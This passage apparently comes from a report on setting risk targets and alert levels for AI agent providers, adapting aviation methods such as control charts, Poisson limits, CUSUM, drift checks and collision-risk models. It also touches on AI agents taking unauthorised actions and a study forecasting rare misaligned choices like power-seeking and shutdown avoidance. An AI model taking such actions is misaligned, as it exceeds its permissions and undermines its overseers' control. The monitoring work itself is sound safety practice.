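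Cohere makes a similar objection in its framework, which leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because Cohere thinks studies of that risk's likelihood are methodologically immature. Ziosi and colleagues list the severity and likelihood of harm among the areas of AI risk analysis with open problems.

Numbers can also make a decision look more rigorous than it was. Staff who want to launch a product can be slightly optimistic at every stage of the calculation. Halving three of the estimates cuts the final risk to an eighth, and none of the three changes would look unreasonable on its own.

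One reply is that capability thresholds depend on guesses too. If a company adds safeguards only when an agent can complete five steps, it has in effect judged that the risk at four is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine that implicit tolerance. By contrast, if the provider publishes its estimate of 50 groups, a police cybercrime unit can point out that the real number is closer to 500.

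Publishing a number also makes it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. A change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is clearly a relaxation, but it is much harder to tell whether a change from "meaningful" to "significant" uplift is one.

Rough estimates can also be good enough for some decisions. In the example, the estimate for completing five steps is 50 times the limit, so the provider would need better safeguards even if the estimate were far too high. The estimate for four steps is half the limit, but the experts could be wrong by a factor of 100, so the true figure could still be well above the limit. The provider should therefore lower its capability threshold to four steps or fewer.

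Aviation is only a partial precedent. Regulators guessed that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, but they also had an accident record and measured failure rates, which AI developers mostly lack for catastrophic harms. That lack of data is a good reason not to let an estimated probability decide a release by itself, but it doesn't justify keeping the estimate secret or failing to make one.

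Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung largely respect this difference, since they propose using the probabilities to choose thresholds and leaving everyday decisions to tests. They also think regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

### When a direction is better than a number

For some indicators, any target would do harm. ICAO gives the example of voluntary safety reporting, where a maximum number of reports may discourage people from reporting problems, and a minimum may lead them to report trivial ones to reach it.

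Suppose employees of the invented provider send 30 reports a month about worrying behaviour by its agents. A fall to 20 could mean that the agents have improved or that some employees have given up reporting, and no target would help managers tell which. They would learn more by reading the reports and checking whether any team has stopped sending them. ICAO lists "increase safety reporting levels" as an example of an objective, so an organisation can aim for more reports without setting a figure.

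ICAO also suggests setting only a direction, such as fewer events each year, when the right final value is hard to determine. This can avoid another problem it warns about, that people relax once they have met a target. The manual's advice is a reasonable guide to when a target is "appropriate" under the amended Annex 19.

But a target that only requires incidents to fall is too easy to meet when they are rare. If the invented provider promised only that serious incidents would fall each year, it would meet that target in nearly half of all years without making its agents any safer.

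## Setting alert levels from past data

An alert level should be high enough that an ordinary bad month does not start a review, but low enough that a serious deterioration does. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1*, which deals with failure rates in aircraft maintenance, sets both conditions and says the right level normally depends on how much past rates vary. Operators can choose between several methods of calculating it, as long as they record which one they use. ICAO's method needs only a spreadsheet and works reasonably well for frequent events, but there are better methods for rare ones.

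### Lines at one, two and three standard deviations

In its 2018 manual, ICAO calculates alert levels from the average and the standard deviation of an indicator's past values. The standard deviation measures how far the values typically lie from their average. To find it, an organisation subtracts the average from each value, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root:

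standard deviation = √(sum of (value − average)² ÷ number of values)

The organisation then sets the alert levels for the next period at one, two and three standard deviations above the average.

Teo demonstrated this at the 2015 workshop with a country's airline incidents. The rates are per 1,000 flight hours.

| Month | Incidents, preceding year | Rate, preceding year | Incidents, current year | Rate, current year |
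|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 0.19 | 9 | 0.17 |
| February | 15 | 0.31 | 8 | 0.18 |
| March | 7 | 0.13 | 10 | 0.21 |
| April | 4 | 0.08 | 11 | 0.23 |
| May | 9 | 0.17 | 13 | 0.27 |
| June | 6 | 0.11 | | |
| July | 5 | 0.09 | | |
| August | 13 | 0.24 | | |
| September | 7 | 0.13 | | |
| October | 10 | 0.19 | | |
| November | 7 | 0.14 | | |
| December | 9 | 0.17 | | |

The preceding year's rates have an average of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The lines, calculated from the unrounded values, are at 0.23, 0.29 and 0.35. Teo gave three rules for deciding when the current year's rates amount to an alert. The last column shows how often each rule would give a false alarm if the rates followed a bell curve and the organisation knew their true average and standard deviation.

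| Rule | Line in the example | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One month above three standard deviations | 0.35 | Once in about 740 months |
| Two months in a row above two standard deviations | 0.29 | Once in about 2,000 months |
| Three months in a row above one standard deviation | 0.23 | Once in about 300 months |

Using all three rules would produce a false alarm about once in 200 months, or 17 years. The months must be consecutive. In a quiz at the workshop, an indicator was above the lowest line in April, July and October, and the correct answer was that there had been no alert. Requiring consecutive months is sensible because chance alone would put at least three months above that line in nearly 30% of years.

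The current year in Teo's data is more worrying. The rate has risen every month since January, and over the first five months it is about a third higher than in the preceding year. But March was below 0.23 and April only just above it, so the earliest possible alert is in June.

### Where the method goes wrong

One bad month in the past data can raise the alert lines enough to hide a later run of bad months. February of the preceding year, with 15 incidents, contributes nearly half of the sum of squares in the standard deviation. Without it, the lines would be at about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.29. March, April and May of the current year would then all be above the lowest line, and the airlines would have had an alert in May. ICAO acknowledges that a more volatile history usually produces a higher alert level, so an organisation with an erratic record can have a higher incident rate before triggering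 an alert than one with a steady record and the same average.

The method also needs more data than many organisations have. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* works through an example with four yearly rates: 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the lines are at 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The indicator had already reached the lowest line in two of the four years. If the true risk stayed the same and the rates followed a bell curve, a new year's rate would be above the lowest line calculated from four values about 25% of the time, and above the highest about 5% of the time.

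Twelve monthly values are better, but a new month would still be above the highest line by chance about 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.13% if the organisation knew the true average and standard deviation. *Looking for Signals on SPC charts*, a guide to control charts in healthcare, says that a similar set of rules from the company Western Electric works best with 20 to 30 data points. The rules miss more real changes with fewer points and give more false alarms with more.

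Resetting the alert line every year can also hide a steady rise in incidents. Suppose an organisation averages 8 incidents a month in the first year and that average rises by 20% a year, more than doubling to 16.6 by the fifth. If the organisation had kept its original line, set three standard deviations above the first year's average, about half of the months in the fifth year would cross it. But if it recalculates the line each January from the previous year's data, the line will have risen to about 25 incidents, and only about 3% of months will reach it.

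Aviation authorities still teach the method, often with little warning about its limits. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's 2025 *Guidance on Development of as SMS Manual* uses the same three lines and resets them every one or two years. It also treats the number of events as "acceptable" if the rate does not breach the alert level. But staying below that level does not show that the number is acceptable, because the level is calculated only from past events, and an airline with a terrible but steady record would never breach it.

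### ICAO's own doubts

ICAO cautions that alert levels, which its manual calls triggers, are useful mainly when an organisation has plenty of specific, trustworthy data and can manage it well. According to the manual, they best suit purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, and are "arguably less relevant" where people interact with the technology, because reliable measurement is harder. State safety programmes and companies' safety management systems both involve such interaction. Annex 19 never required a trigger for every indicator.

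The Kenya Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Performance Management* (2023) repeats ICAO's description of the method almost word for word but leaves this warning out of its section on monitoring. A company following that document could easily think the alert levels were equally reliable for every indicator.

AI agents have something in common with both engines and airlines. The provider can record every action an agent takes, much as sensors record an engine's temperature, but customers decide what to ask for and change their habits without telling anyone. The warning therefore applies to AI providers too, though they can respond by choosing a method that suits the number of events.

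### Poisson limits for rare events

For rare events, a provider can estimate the scatter from the average monthly count alone. If incidents arise independently and at a constant average rate, the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, and their standard deviation is the square root of their average. The airlines in Teo's example averaged 8.5 incidents a month, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.9. The actual figure was 3.1, so nearly all of the "volatility" that loosened their alert level was what chance would produce.

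The probability of having at least A incidents in a month, when the average is μ, is:

P(A or more) = 1 − sum of (e^−μ × μ^k ÷ k!) for k from 0 to A − 1

The hypothetical provider averages 8 serious incidents a month. A common rule sets the limit at μ + 3√μ, where μ is the monthly average. The limit here is 16.5, so the provider would start a review at 17 incidents. If the average stayed at 8, the chance of 17 or more in a month would be 0.37%, or one false alarm in about 270 months. If the average doubled to 16, the chance of an alert each month would be 43%, and the first alert would take 2.3 months on average.

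| Start a review at | False alarms | Chance per month of catching a rise to 12 | Chance per month of catching a rise to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 incidents | Once in 9 months | 54% | 87% |
| 14 incidents | Once in 29 months | 32% | 73% |
| 17 incidents | Once in 270 months | 10% | 43% |
| 20 incidents | Once in about 4,000 months | 2% | 19% |

There is no statistical reason to prefer 17. The choice depends on how the burden of a false alarm compares with the harm from a delay. If a review takes two employees one week, 14 may well be the better level. The provider would conduct one unnecessary review every two and a half years, but it would detect a doubling almost a month sooner on average. Each month of delay means about 8 extra serious incidents.

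False alarms do more harm than wasting staff time, though. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, explains that people who adjust a process in response to chance variation make its results more variable. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called this "tampering". The provider might withdraw a useful agent tool after a random bad month, see the count fall back to normal and conclude that the tool had been the problem. False alarms also become more frequent as the number of indicators grows. If the provider had five indicators and each gave a false alarm once in 270 months, it would get a false alarm about every four and a half years.

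The provider has to recalculate the limit when its workload changes. At 0.4 serious incidents per million tasks, 25 million tasks a month would produce an average of 10 incidents instead of 8, and the same rule would give a limit of 20.

The incidents also have to be independent. If one faulty update harms six customers on the same day, the provider has six serious incidents with one cause. The Poisson formula would make this look like much stronger evidence of a general deterioration than it is. One solution is to count separate causes for the alert while still counting every harmed customer towards the target. Someone should investigate an update that harms six people whether or not the monthly count has reached 17.

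### Cumulative sums for small, lasting increases

A monthly limit uses only the latest month's count. If the provider's average rose from 8 to 12 incidents a month, the provider would wait 10 months on average for a month with 17 or more, even though consecutive months with 11, 13 and 12 incidents would be a strong sign that something had changed.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over time. After each period, the provider updates a running total:

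new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + incidents − k)

The allowance k is a number between the normal average and the higher average that the provider wants to detect. The running total stays near zero while incidents are at their normal level, because k is larger than the usual count, and tends to climb when they are not. When it reaches a decision level, h, there is an alert. For counts, the textbook gives this formula:

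k = (higher average − normal average) ÷ ln(higher average ÷ normal average)

Suppose the provider updates its total twice a month, when it normally has 4 incidents, and wants to detect a rise to 6. The formula gives 2 ÷ ln(1.5), or 4.9, which rounds to 5. With h set at 10, the chart might develop like this:

| Month | Incidents in each half | Monthly total | Running total after each half |
|---|---|---|---|
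| 1 | 4, 3 | 7 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 7, 5 | 12 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 6, 8 | 14 | 3, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 7 | 11 | 5, 7 |
| 5 | 6, 8 | 14 | 8, 11 |

No month comes close to 17 incidents, but the running total passes 10 at the end of the fifth month. The next table compares the average wait for an alert under the two methods. Most of the CUSUM figures are converted from the textbook's half-month figures.

| True monthly average | Monthly limit of 17 | CUSUM with k = 5 and h = 10 |
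|---|---|---|
| 8 (no change, so a false alarm) | 270 months | 211 months |
| 10 | 37 months | 15 months |
| 12 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 14 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 16 | 2.3 months | 2 months |
| 20 | 1.3 months | 1.3 months |

The CUSUM detects a 50% rise in half the time a simple limit takes, but it gives a false alarm every 18 years instead of every 22. Its advantage disappears for large increases, because one very bad month can cross a simple limit. The textbook therefore suggests using both kinds of chart. Together they would give the provider a false alarm about once every ten years.

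The textbook also gives an example from a Motorola factory, where staff pulled on thin gold wires until they broke and counted the breaks that suggested too much energy in the bonding process. The CUSUM gave an alert at the tenth sample, and a chart with a simple limit gave one at the fourteenth.

After an alert and an attempted fix, the provider can restart the running total at half of h instead of zero. If the average is still 12 a month, this "head start" cuts the average wait for another alert from about five months to three, so the provider finds out sooner that the fix failed. False alarms become only slightly more common.

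Late reports lengthen all of these waits. The provider treats its incident figures as provisional for 60 days, so it should recalculate the running total as new reports arrive rather than fix each half-month's count on the last day of that period.

### When there are thousands of events

Unauthorised actions have the opposite problem. With 2,000 a month, the Poisson standard deviation is about 45 (the square root of 2,000), so the three-deviation limit is 2,134 and a rise of just 7% would start a review.

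The count of unauthorised actions depends on what customers ask for as well as on how reliable the agents are, so an alert doesn't always mean the agents have become less reliable. In the earlier example, 5% of tasks were long, and these went wrong six times as often as short ones. If the share of long tasks rose to 7%, there would be about 2,160 unauthorised actions a month, enough to trigger an alert even if the agents hadn't changed.

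The provider can allow for this by adding the ordinary variation in its underlying rate to the variation from chance:

standard deviation = √(average + (v × average)²)

Here v is the typical month-to-month variation in the underlying rate, as a fraction. If v is 5%, the standard deviation is 110 instead of 45, and the limit is about 2,330, or 16% above the average. With the pure Poisson limit of 2,134, the provider would have a false alarm about one month in nine. For serious incidents, the same 5% raises the standard deviation only from 2.83 to 2.86.

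The provider can estimate v from a year or two of monthly counts by checking how much more they vary than a Poisson distribution predicts. Alternatively, it can use ICAO's method, which includes the ordinary variation because it measures the actual scatter. That method is too erratic for 8 events a month but quite good for 2,000, provided the baseline covers enough months. This agrees with ICAO's advice that triggers work best with ample data.

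Reviewing only a sample of the classifier's flags adds uncertainty. If reviewers check 400 flags a month, as in the earlier example, sampling error alone gives the estimated rate a standard deviation of about 6%. This is more than twice the Poisson figure of 2%, so the provider must include sampling error in the calculation or check more flags.

A better approach is to remove some of the ordinary variation by setting separate alert levels for short and long tasks. The provider should also decide how large an increase must be to warrant a review. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, distinguishes tests of whether two samples differ from measures of how much they differ. With 2,000 events a month, a difference can easily be statistically significant but too small to matter, so the provider might ignore any rise of less than 10% unless it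 lasts several months.

### When a new model replaces the old one

All of these methods assume that the past is a fair guide to the present. An AI provider may replace its model several times a year, and the new model may fail more or less often, or in different ways. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists model updates, changing prompts and changing users among the reasons to keep monitoring a system after release. It also cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift.

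If the provider starts a new baseline with each model, a worse model will get a looser alert level. This is the same problem that yearly resets cause, but it happens faster. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes two ways of measuring changes in a model's behaviour, comparing it with the previous period or with the original baseline. The provider should do both, the first to see what changed with the latest model and the second to see whether several small deteriorations have added up to a large one.

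It can start before the launch. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes running consecutive versions of a system on the same stored requests and calculating a simple drift statistic:

drift = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes

An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If two versions choose different outcomes for 150 of 5,000 stored tasks, the drift is 3%, and staff have 150 tasks to inspect. The new version may have been right in most of them, so drift does not necessarily mean failure. Drift also misses good answers that become bad ones, because both count as the same outcome. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness separately and adding a set of fresh requests. For the invented provider, a set of 5,000 ordinary tasks would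 have only about a 40% chance of containing any unauthorised action, so the stored set should include many tasks that have gone wrong before.

The provider can then give the new model a random 10% of real tasks and the old model the rest. Changes in what customers ask for will affect both models equally, so they will not distort the comparison. If the new model were as reliable as the old one, reviewers who checked every flag would confirm about 160 unauthorised actions in its 2 million tasks each month. If it were 25% worse, they would confirm about 200. That difference is three times the standard deviation expected from chance, so one month would usually be enough to notice it.

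The provider could learn almost nothing from serious incidents at this stage, since it would expect fewer than one a month from the new model. It would have to rely on unauthorised actions as a precursor. But the estimate that about one in 340 of them leads to a serious incident came from the old model. A new model might take fewer unauthorised actions but more harmful ones, so reviewers should also compare the severity of the two models' unauthorised actions.

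Some companies won't know that a model has changed. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with a hospital system at the University of California, San Francisco, that uses an AI scribe to draft clinical notes. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, they point out that suppliers often update such products unannounced and say little about how the drafts will change.

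Their monitor works like a series of bets. Before each new note, it makes a guess about how the notes have changed, for example that they have become more concise. It then checks whether the new note fits that guess better than a calibration set of older notes does. The monitor's "winnings" follow this formula:

new winnings = (1 + old winnings) × (1 + stake × return)

The return is positive when the new note fits the guess better than the older notes do on average, and negative when it fits worse. If nothing has changed, the bets should not make money on average, whatever strategy the monitor uses. An alert occurs when the winnings reach a preset level. With a large enough calibration set, which in experiments was as few as 30 notes, a level of 1,000 means an average of at least 1,000 notes between false alarms. A higher level makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of real changes,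 just as a higher limit on monthly incidents does.

The researchers tested this on notes from the 60 days before and after a known update in the rheumatology department. Monitors that could adjust which kind of change they tested for detected the update much sooner than monitors that always tested for the same kind. After the update, clinicians made fewer edits to restructure the notes or cut unnecessary content, and many of the rheumatologists said the notes had improved. The change was real but mostly for the better, so an alert from such a monitor is a reason to investigate and does not show that patients are at greater risk.

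Thirty examples are enough here because most notes show some sign of the change. They would be far too few to find a new rate of unauthorised actions, since 30 of the provider's tasks would contain 0.003 of them on average. The provider could use a betting monitor to detect that its agents were behaving differently, but would still need millions of tasks to learn whether they were breaking the rules more often.

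Asking a language model to watch for changes is simpler, but it can produce many false alarms. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), researchers gave GLM-5.2 hourly summaries of a computer service from ten normal days and from each new day, and asked it daily whether the service had changed. GLM-5.2 reported a change before any had happened in 57% of 46 test runs with programs written by OpenAI's Codex, and in 71% to 100% of runs with programs written by three other models. A provider that used a language model this way would first have to measure its false alarms, as with any other alert.

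Once the new model handles all tasks, the hypothetical provider still needs a rule for setting its alert level for serious incidents. It might record 24 incidents in the first three months, which would average 8 a month, the same as before. But the true average could plausibly be from 5 to 12 a month, so three months of data is too little to set a new baseline. After a year with 96 incidents, the range would be about 6.5 to 10.

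The provider should therefore keep the old level of 17 for the first year, adjusted for the number of tasks, unless good evidence shows that the new model is safer. If incidents fall to 4 a month and stay there, the same method would give an alert level of 11, and the provider should adopt it. If the level stayed at 17, the rate could double to 8 again with little chance of an alert. The provider can justify raising the level if a better detector finds incidents the old one missed, but not if a new model causes more incidents.

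## Handling harms too rare to have a baseline

The hypothetical provider has never had a catastrophe, so it cannot calculate a target or an alert level from past counts. Its clean record, at 240 million tasks a year, still leaves a wide range of catastrophe rates possible.

### What zero events prove

Suppose that every task has the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe, whatever happens in the others. The chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. Statisticians rule out a value of p at 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore where:

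e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a provider's agents complete 240 million tasks in a year without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of one catastrophe per 80 million tasks, or three a year. A provider whose agents caused three catastrophes a year on average would still have a 5% chance of a year with none.

Halving the limit takes a clean record twice as long. To show that its agents cause no more than one catastrophe a century, the provider would need 300 clean years at its present workload. Ten equally safe providers could show this in 30 years by pooling their records. But providers change their models. If this provider replaced its model every three months and counted only the current model's 60 million tasks, it could not rule out a rate of 12 catastrophes a year.

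### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours (114,000 years), the target aircraft designers use. The rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 34 years even with 10,000 copies running day and night.

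*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates how likely a system that has not yet failed is to keep running without failure. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and the system runs for a time t without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time s without failing is about t ÷ (t + s). After one failure-free year, the provider would have only a 50% chance of a second failure-free year, and it would need 99 failure-free years to have a 99% chance of another. An observer with good prior reasons to trust the system could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the failure-free record.

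The testing required is more feasible for driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74 after one event. Waymo's cars have already driven almost 275 million miles, so a company can collect this evidence about road deaths in a reasonable time, but it would need 275 billion miles for a harm a thousand times rarer.

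### How aviation sets a number anyway

Air traffic controllers now keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, instead of 2,000, at altitudes between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet. This "reduced vertical separation" makes room for more flights and saves fuel, but it leaves less margin when an aircraft is at the wrong height. In 2002, ICAO decided that every region using reduced separation must keep checking whether the risk stays below a "target level of safety". ICAO's *Guidance Material for the Continued Safety Monitoring of the Asia-Pacific RVSM Airspace* (2026) defines this as the level of risk "considered acceptable in particular circumstances".

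The target is no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Checking it by counting collisions would take 600 million flight hours without one. Aircraft in the Pacific monitoring area fly about 3.84 million hours a year, according to ICAO's *Outcomes from FIT-Asia/16 and RASMAG/31* (2026), so this method is impractical there because it would take about 156 years.

Regional monitoring agencies calculate the risk instead, as the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) explains. They add the technical risk from faulty altimeters and other equipment to the operational risk from pilot and controller mistakes and events such as turbulence. Technical risk also has its own limit of 2.5 per billion hours.

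For technical risk, the agencies treat each aircraft as a box. Two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap lengthways, sideways and vertically at the same moment. If one aircraft overtakes others six times an hour and each pass takes a minute, it spends a tenth of its time alongside another. The agencies then multiply by the chances of overlap in the other two directions. For aircraft flying the same way on parallel tracks, the full formula is:

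collision rate = E × (L ÷ D) × Py × Pz × (u ÷ 2L + v ÷ 2W + w ÷ 2H)

L, W and H are the length, width and height of the box, and u, v and w are the relative speeds in those three directions. Py and Pz are the probabilities of sideways and vertical overlap. E, the "occupancy", measures how many other aircraft are within distance D. If 80 aircraft pass a checkpoint and the agency counts 160 close pairs, E is 2.

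The estimated risk can depend heavily on a single input. The monitoring agency for much of Asia had taken Pz from the official performance specification, which gives 1.7 in 100 million. When it used measured height errors instead, it got about 1.2 in 100 billion, according to ICAO's *Estimation of Vertical Overlap Probability (Pz) Update* (2020). The second value would make this part of the estimated risk nearly 1,500 times smaller without any change to the aircraft. The agency had deliberately chosen the more cautious value, which is sensible when nobody can check the estimate against actual collisions.

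Agencies estimate operational risk from the reports that air traffic services file for each "large height deviation", in which an aircraft is at least 300 feet from its expected height. A panel of specialists works out how many minutes the aircraft spent at the wrong level and how many levels it crossed, and the agency multiplies these by the collision risk per minute and per level. The agencies can convert these precursors into a collision rate because traffic records show how often another aircraft is likely to be in the way.

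A country can also use the model before it makes a change. *Airspace Safety Assessment for Implementation of the Japanese Domestic Reduced Vertical Separation* estimated the risk at 4.1 per billion hours, below the target, before Japan adopted the closer spacing.

### Eight years above the target

ICAO's *2025 Central East Pacific Traffic Flow Assessment (Hot Spot N)* (2026) reports an estimated risk above 5 per billion hours between Hawaii and mainland North America in every year from 2018 to 2025.

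| Year | Reported height deviations | Estimated risk per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11 | 23.7 |
| 2019 | 36 | 16.4 |
| 2020 | 29 | 17.3 |
| 2021 | 42 | 23.7 |
| 2022 | 44 | 21.2 |
| 2023 | 37 | 12.0 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15.1 |
| 2025 | 42 | 6.4 |

The number of deviations is a poor guide to the risk, because one long deviation can matter more than many short ones. ICAO's *2024 Central East Pacific Traffic Flow Assessment* (2025) attributes 92% of the estimated risk in 2024 to 31 errors in handovers between controllers in Honolulu and Oakland. In each case, Oakland did not have corrected flight details when the aircraft entered its airspace, and the errors took up to 17 minutes to fix.

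ICAO's regional advisory group put the route on its list of hot spots in 2019. In 2021 a task force found that the Honolulu software could not send updated details to Oakland. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, planned to install a new system by the end of 2025 but now expects to in 2027. In the meantime, Honolulu's controllers calculate when each aircraft will reach the boundary and relay it by hand. Oakland has trained its controllers to correct flight details and has added an on-screen warning of possible conflicts.

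The estimate fell by 57% in 2025, and ICAO credits these measures. Part of the fall may come from a change in counting. Analysts used to count a deviation as lasting until a controller corrected the flight details. From 2025, they counted it as ending earlier if a controller had already asked the aircraft for its position. The change is defensible, since a controller who asks is paying attention to the aircraft. But ICAO did not recalculate the 2024 figure the same way, so it is unclear how much safer the route became.

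None of these measures cut traffic or restored the 2,000-foot spacing. That may be reasonable, as the risk on a four-hour flight in 2024 was only about 1 in 17 million. The estimate was still useful because the authorities learned from it which fault to fix, years before they could have learned this from a collision. AIN's *FAA Worries About Oceanic Altitude Deviations* (2013) described an earlier case, in which most of the crew errors behind altitude deviations over the oceans came from misunderstood clearances, and the FAA sent a safety alert to operators.

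The method depends on people reporting their mistakes. In Indonesia, reported deviations rose from 102 in 2024 to 196 in 2025, while the estimated risk hardly changed, according to ICAO's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Jakarta and Ujung Pandang Flight Information Regions* (2026). The rise could mean more errors or better reporting. North Korea reported no deviations, and ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026) lists the risk in its airspace as zero, below the target. But its airspace had only 319 flight hours in 2025. At the Asia-Pacific average of one report of a large deviation per 13,309 hours, that much traffic would produce one report about every 42 years.

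### Precursor rates for AI

An AI provider could try the same approach with its own precursors:

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × probability that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

The hypothetical provider has 96 serious incidents a year, and none has become a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the probability that one does could be as high as 3 in 96. Multiplying this by 96 gives an upper limit of three catastrophes a year, the same limit the provider started with. Using its 24,000 unauthorised actions instead gives the same result, since 24,000 × (3 ÷ 24,000) is also 3. Counting precursors can't lower the limit unless the provider has separate evidence of how often they become catastrophes, as aviation does from its traffic records.

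A provider can learn something about how often a rare harm might occur by testing the barriers between more frequent incidents and that harm. Suppose its agents gain unauthorised access to industrial control software four times a year. In exercises, the provider's monitoring fails to stop 1 in 20 such intrusions, and the customer's protections fail to stop 1 in 50. If the two barriers fail independently, an intrusion gets through both 0.004 times a year (4 × 1/20 × 1/50), or once in 250 years. But the same unusual method might defeat both. If every intrusion that gets past the customer's protections also gets past the monitoring, the rate is 0.08 a year (4 × 1/50), or once in 12.5 years.

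The provider can set an alert level for the intrusions themselves without that calculation. They average one a quarter, so the provider could start a wider review whenever a quarter has four or more. This would cause a false alarm about once every 13 years, and if the average tripled, an alert would take about nine months on average. The provider should still investigate every intrusion separately, given what one could lead to.

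This covers only catastrophes that begin with such an intrusion. An agent that helps a customer with a biological weapon may never exceed its permissions. The provider needs a different precursor for those cases, such as the number of dangerous requests that got past its safeguards.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

A provider can also look for warning signs before anything goes wrong in use. In an ordinary safety test, a model answers each prompt once and testers record whether the answer was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence. A prompt that looks safe when tried once may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

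The largest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If Q is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the researchers expect a roughly straight line for large n:

−ln(−ln Q) = c + d × ln n

The method fits c and d to the ten highest values in a small test and extends the line to a larger number of prompts. If a provider tests 1,000 prompts and finds the first two values in this table, the formula gives the rest.

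| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Trying each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. Yet among a million prompts, the provider should expect one that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts. Harm can also come from many weak prompts together. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

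The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

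The forecasting method also worked fairly well for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the instructions that gave the model a role, such as medical or sales assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently when given a real task.

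Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they started with. They expect the method to extend much further but have not shown that it does. The invented provider handles 240 million tasks a year, so it would need about 240,000 test prompts to stay within the range they tried. The forecasts also assume that customers' prompts resemble the test prompts. They cover only behaviour that testers can recognise in an answer, so they could miss a catastrophe that develops over weeks from thousands of harmless-looking steps.

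Despite these limits, the researchers suggest using the forecast for monitoring, and a provider can recalculate it every month from recent prompts. If the provider regarded a 1 in 100 chance for the worst prompt as dangerous, it could set the alert level at 1 in 1,000 to allow for a tenfold error. Since more than a quarter of the researchers' forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten, an even lower level would be safer for the worst harms.

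### Risk models built from expert estimates

The forecasts describe what a model might say or do, but not how much harm would follow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate the harm itself. Their team, led by SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

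The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change as AI models improved on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. A computer simulation drew thousands of values from these estimates to produce a range for the total.

For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. For seven of the nine attacks, the estimated damage was higher with the AI models of the time than without AI. It rose again when the researchers assumed an AI model that could do every task in the tests. No single factor explained the increase across all nine attacks.

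The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their answers varied more for harder tests. The language models estimated lower total risk than the experts and were more certain of their estimates, especially at high levels of AI ability. This is worrying because it makes the risk in the most dangerous cases look smaller and better understood.

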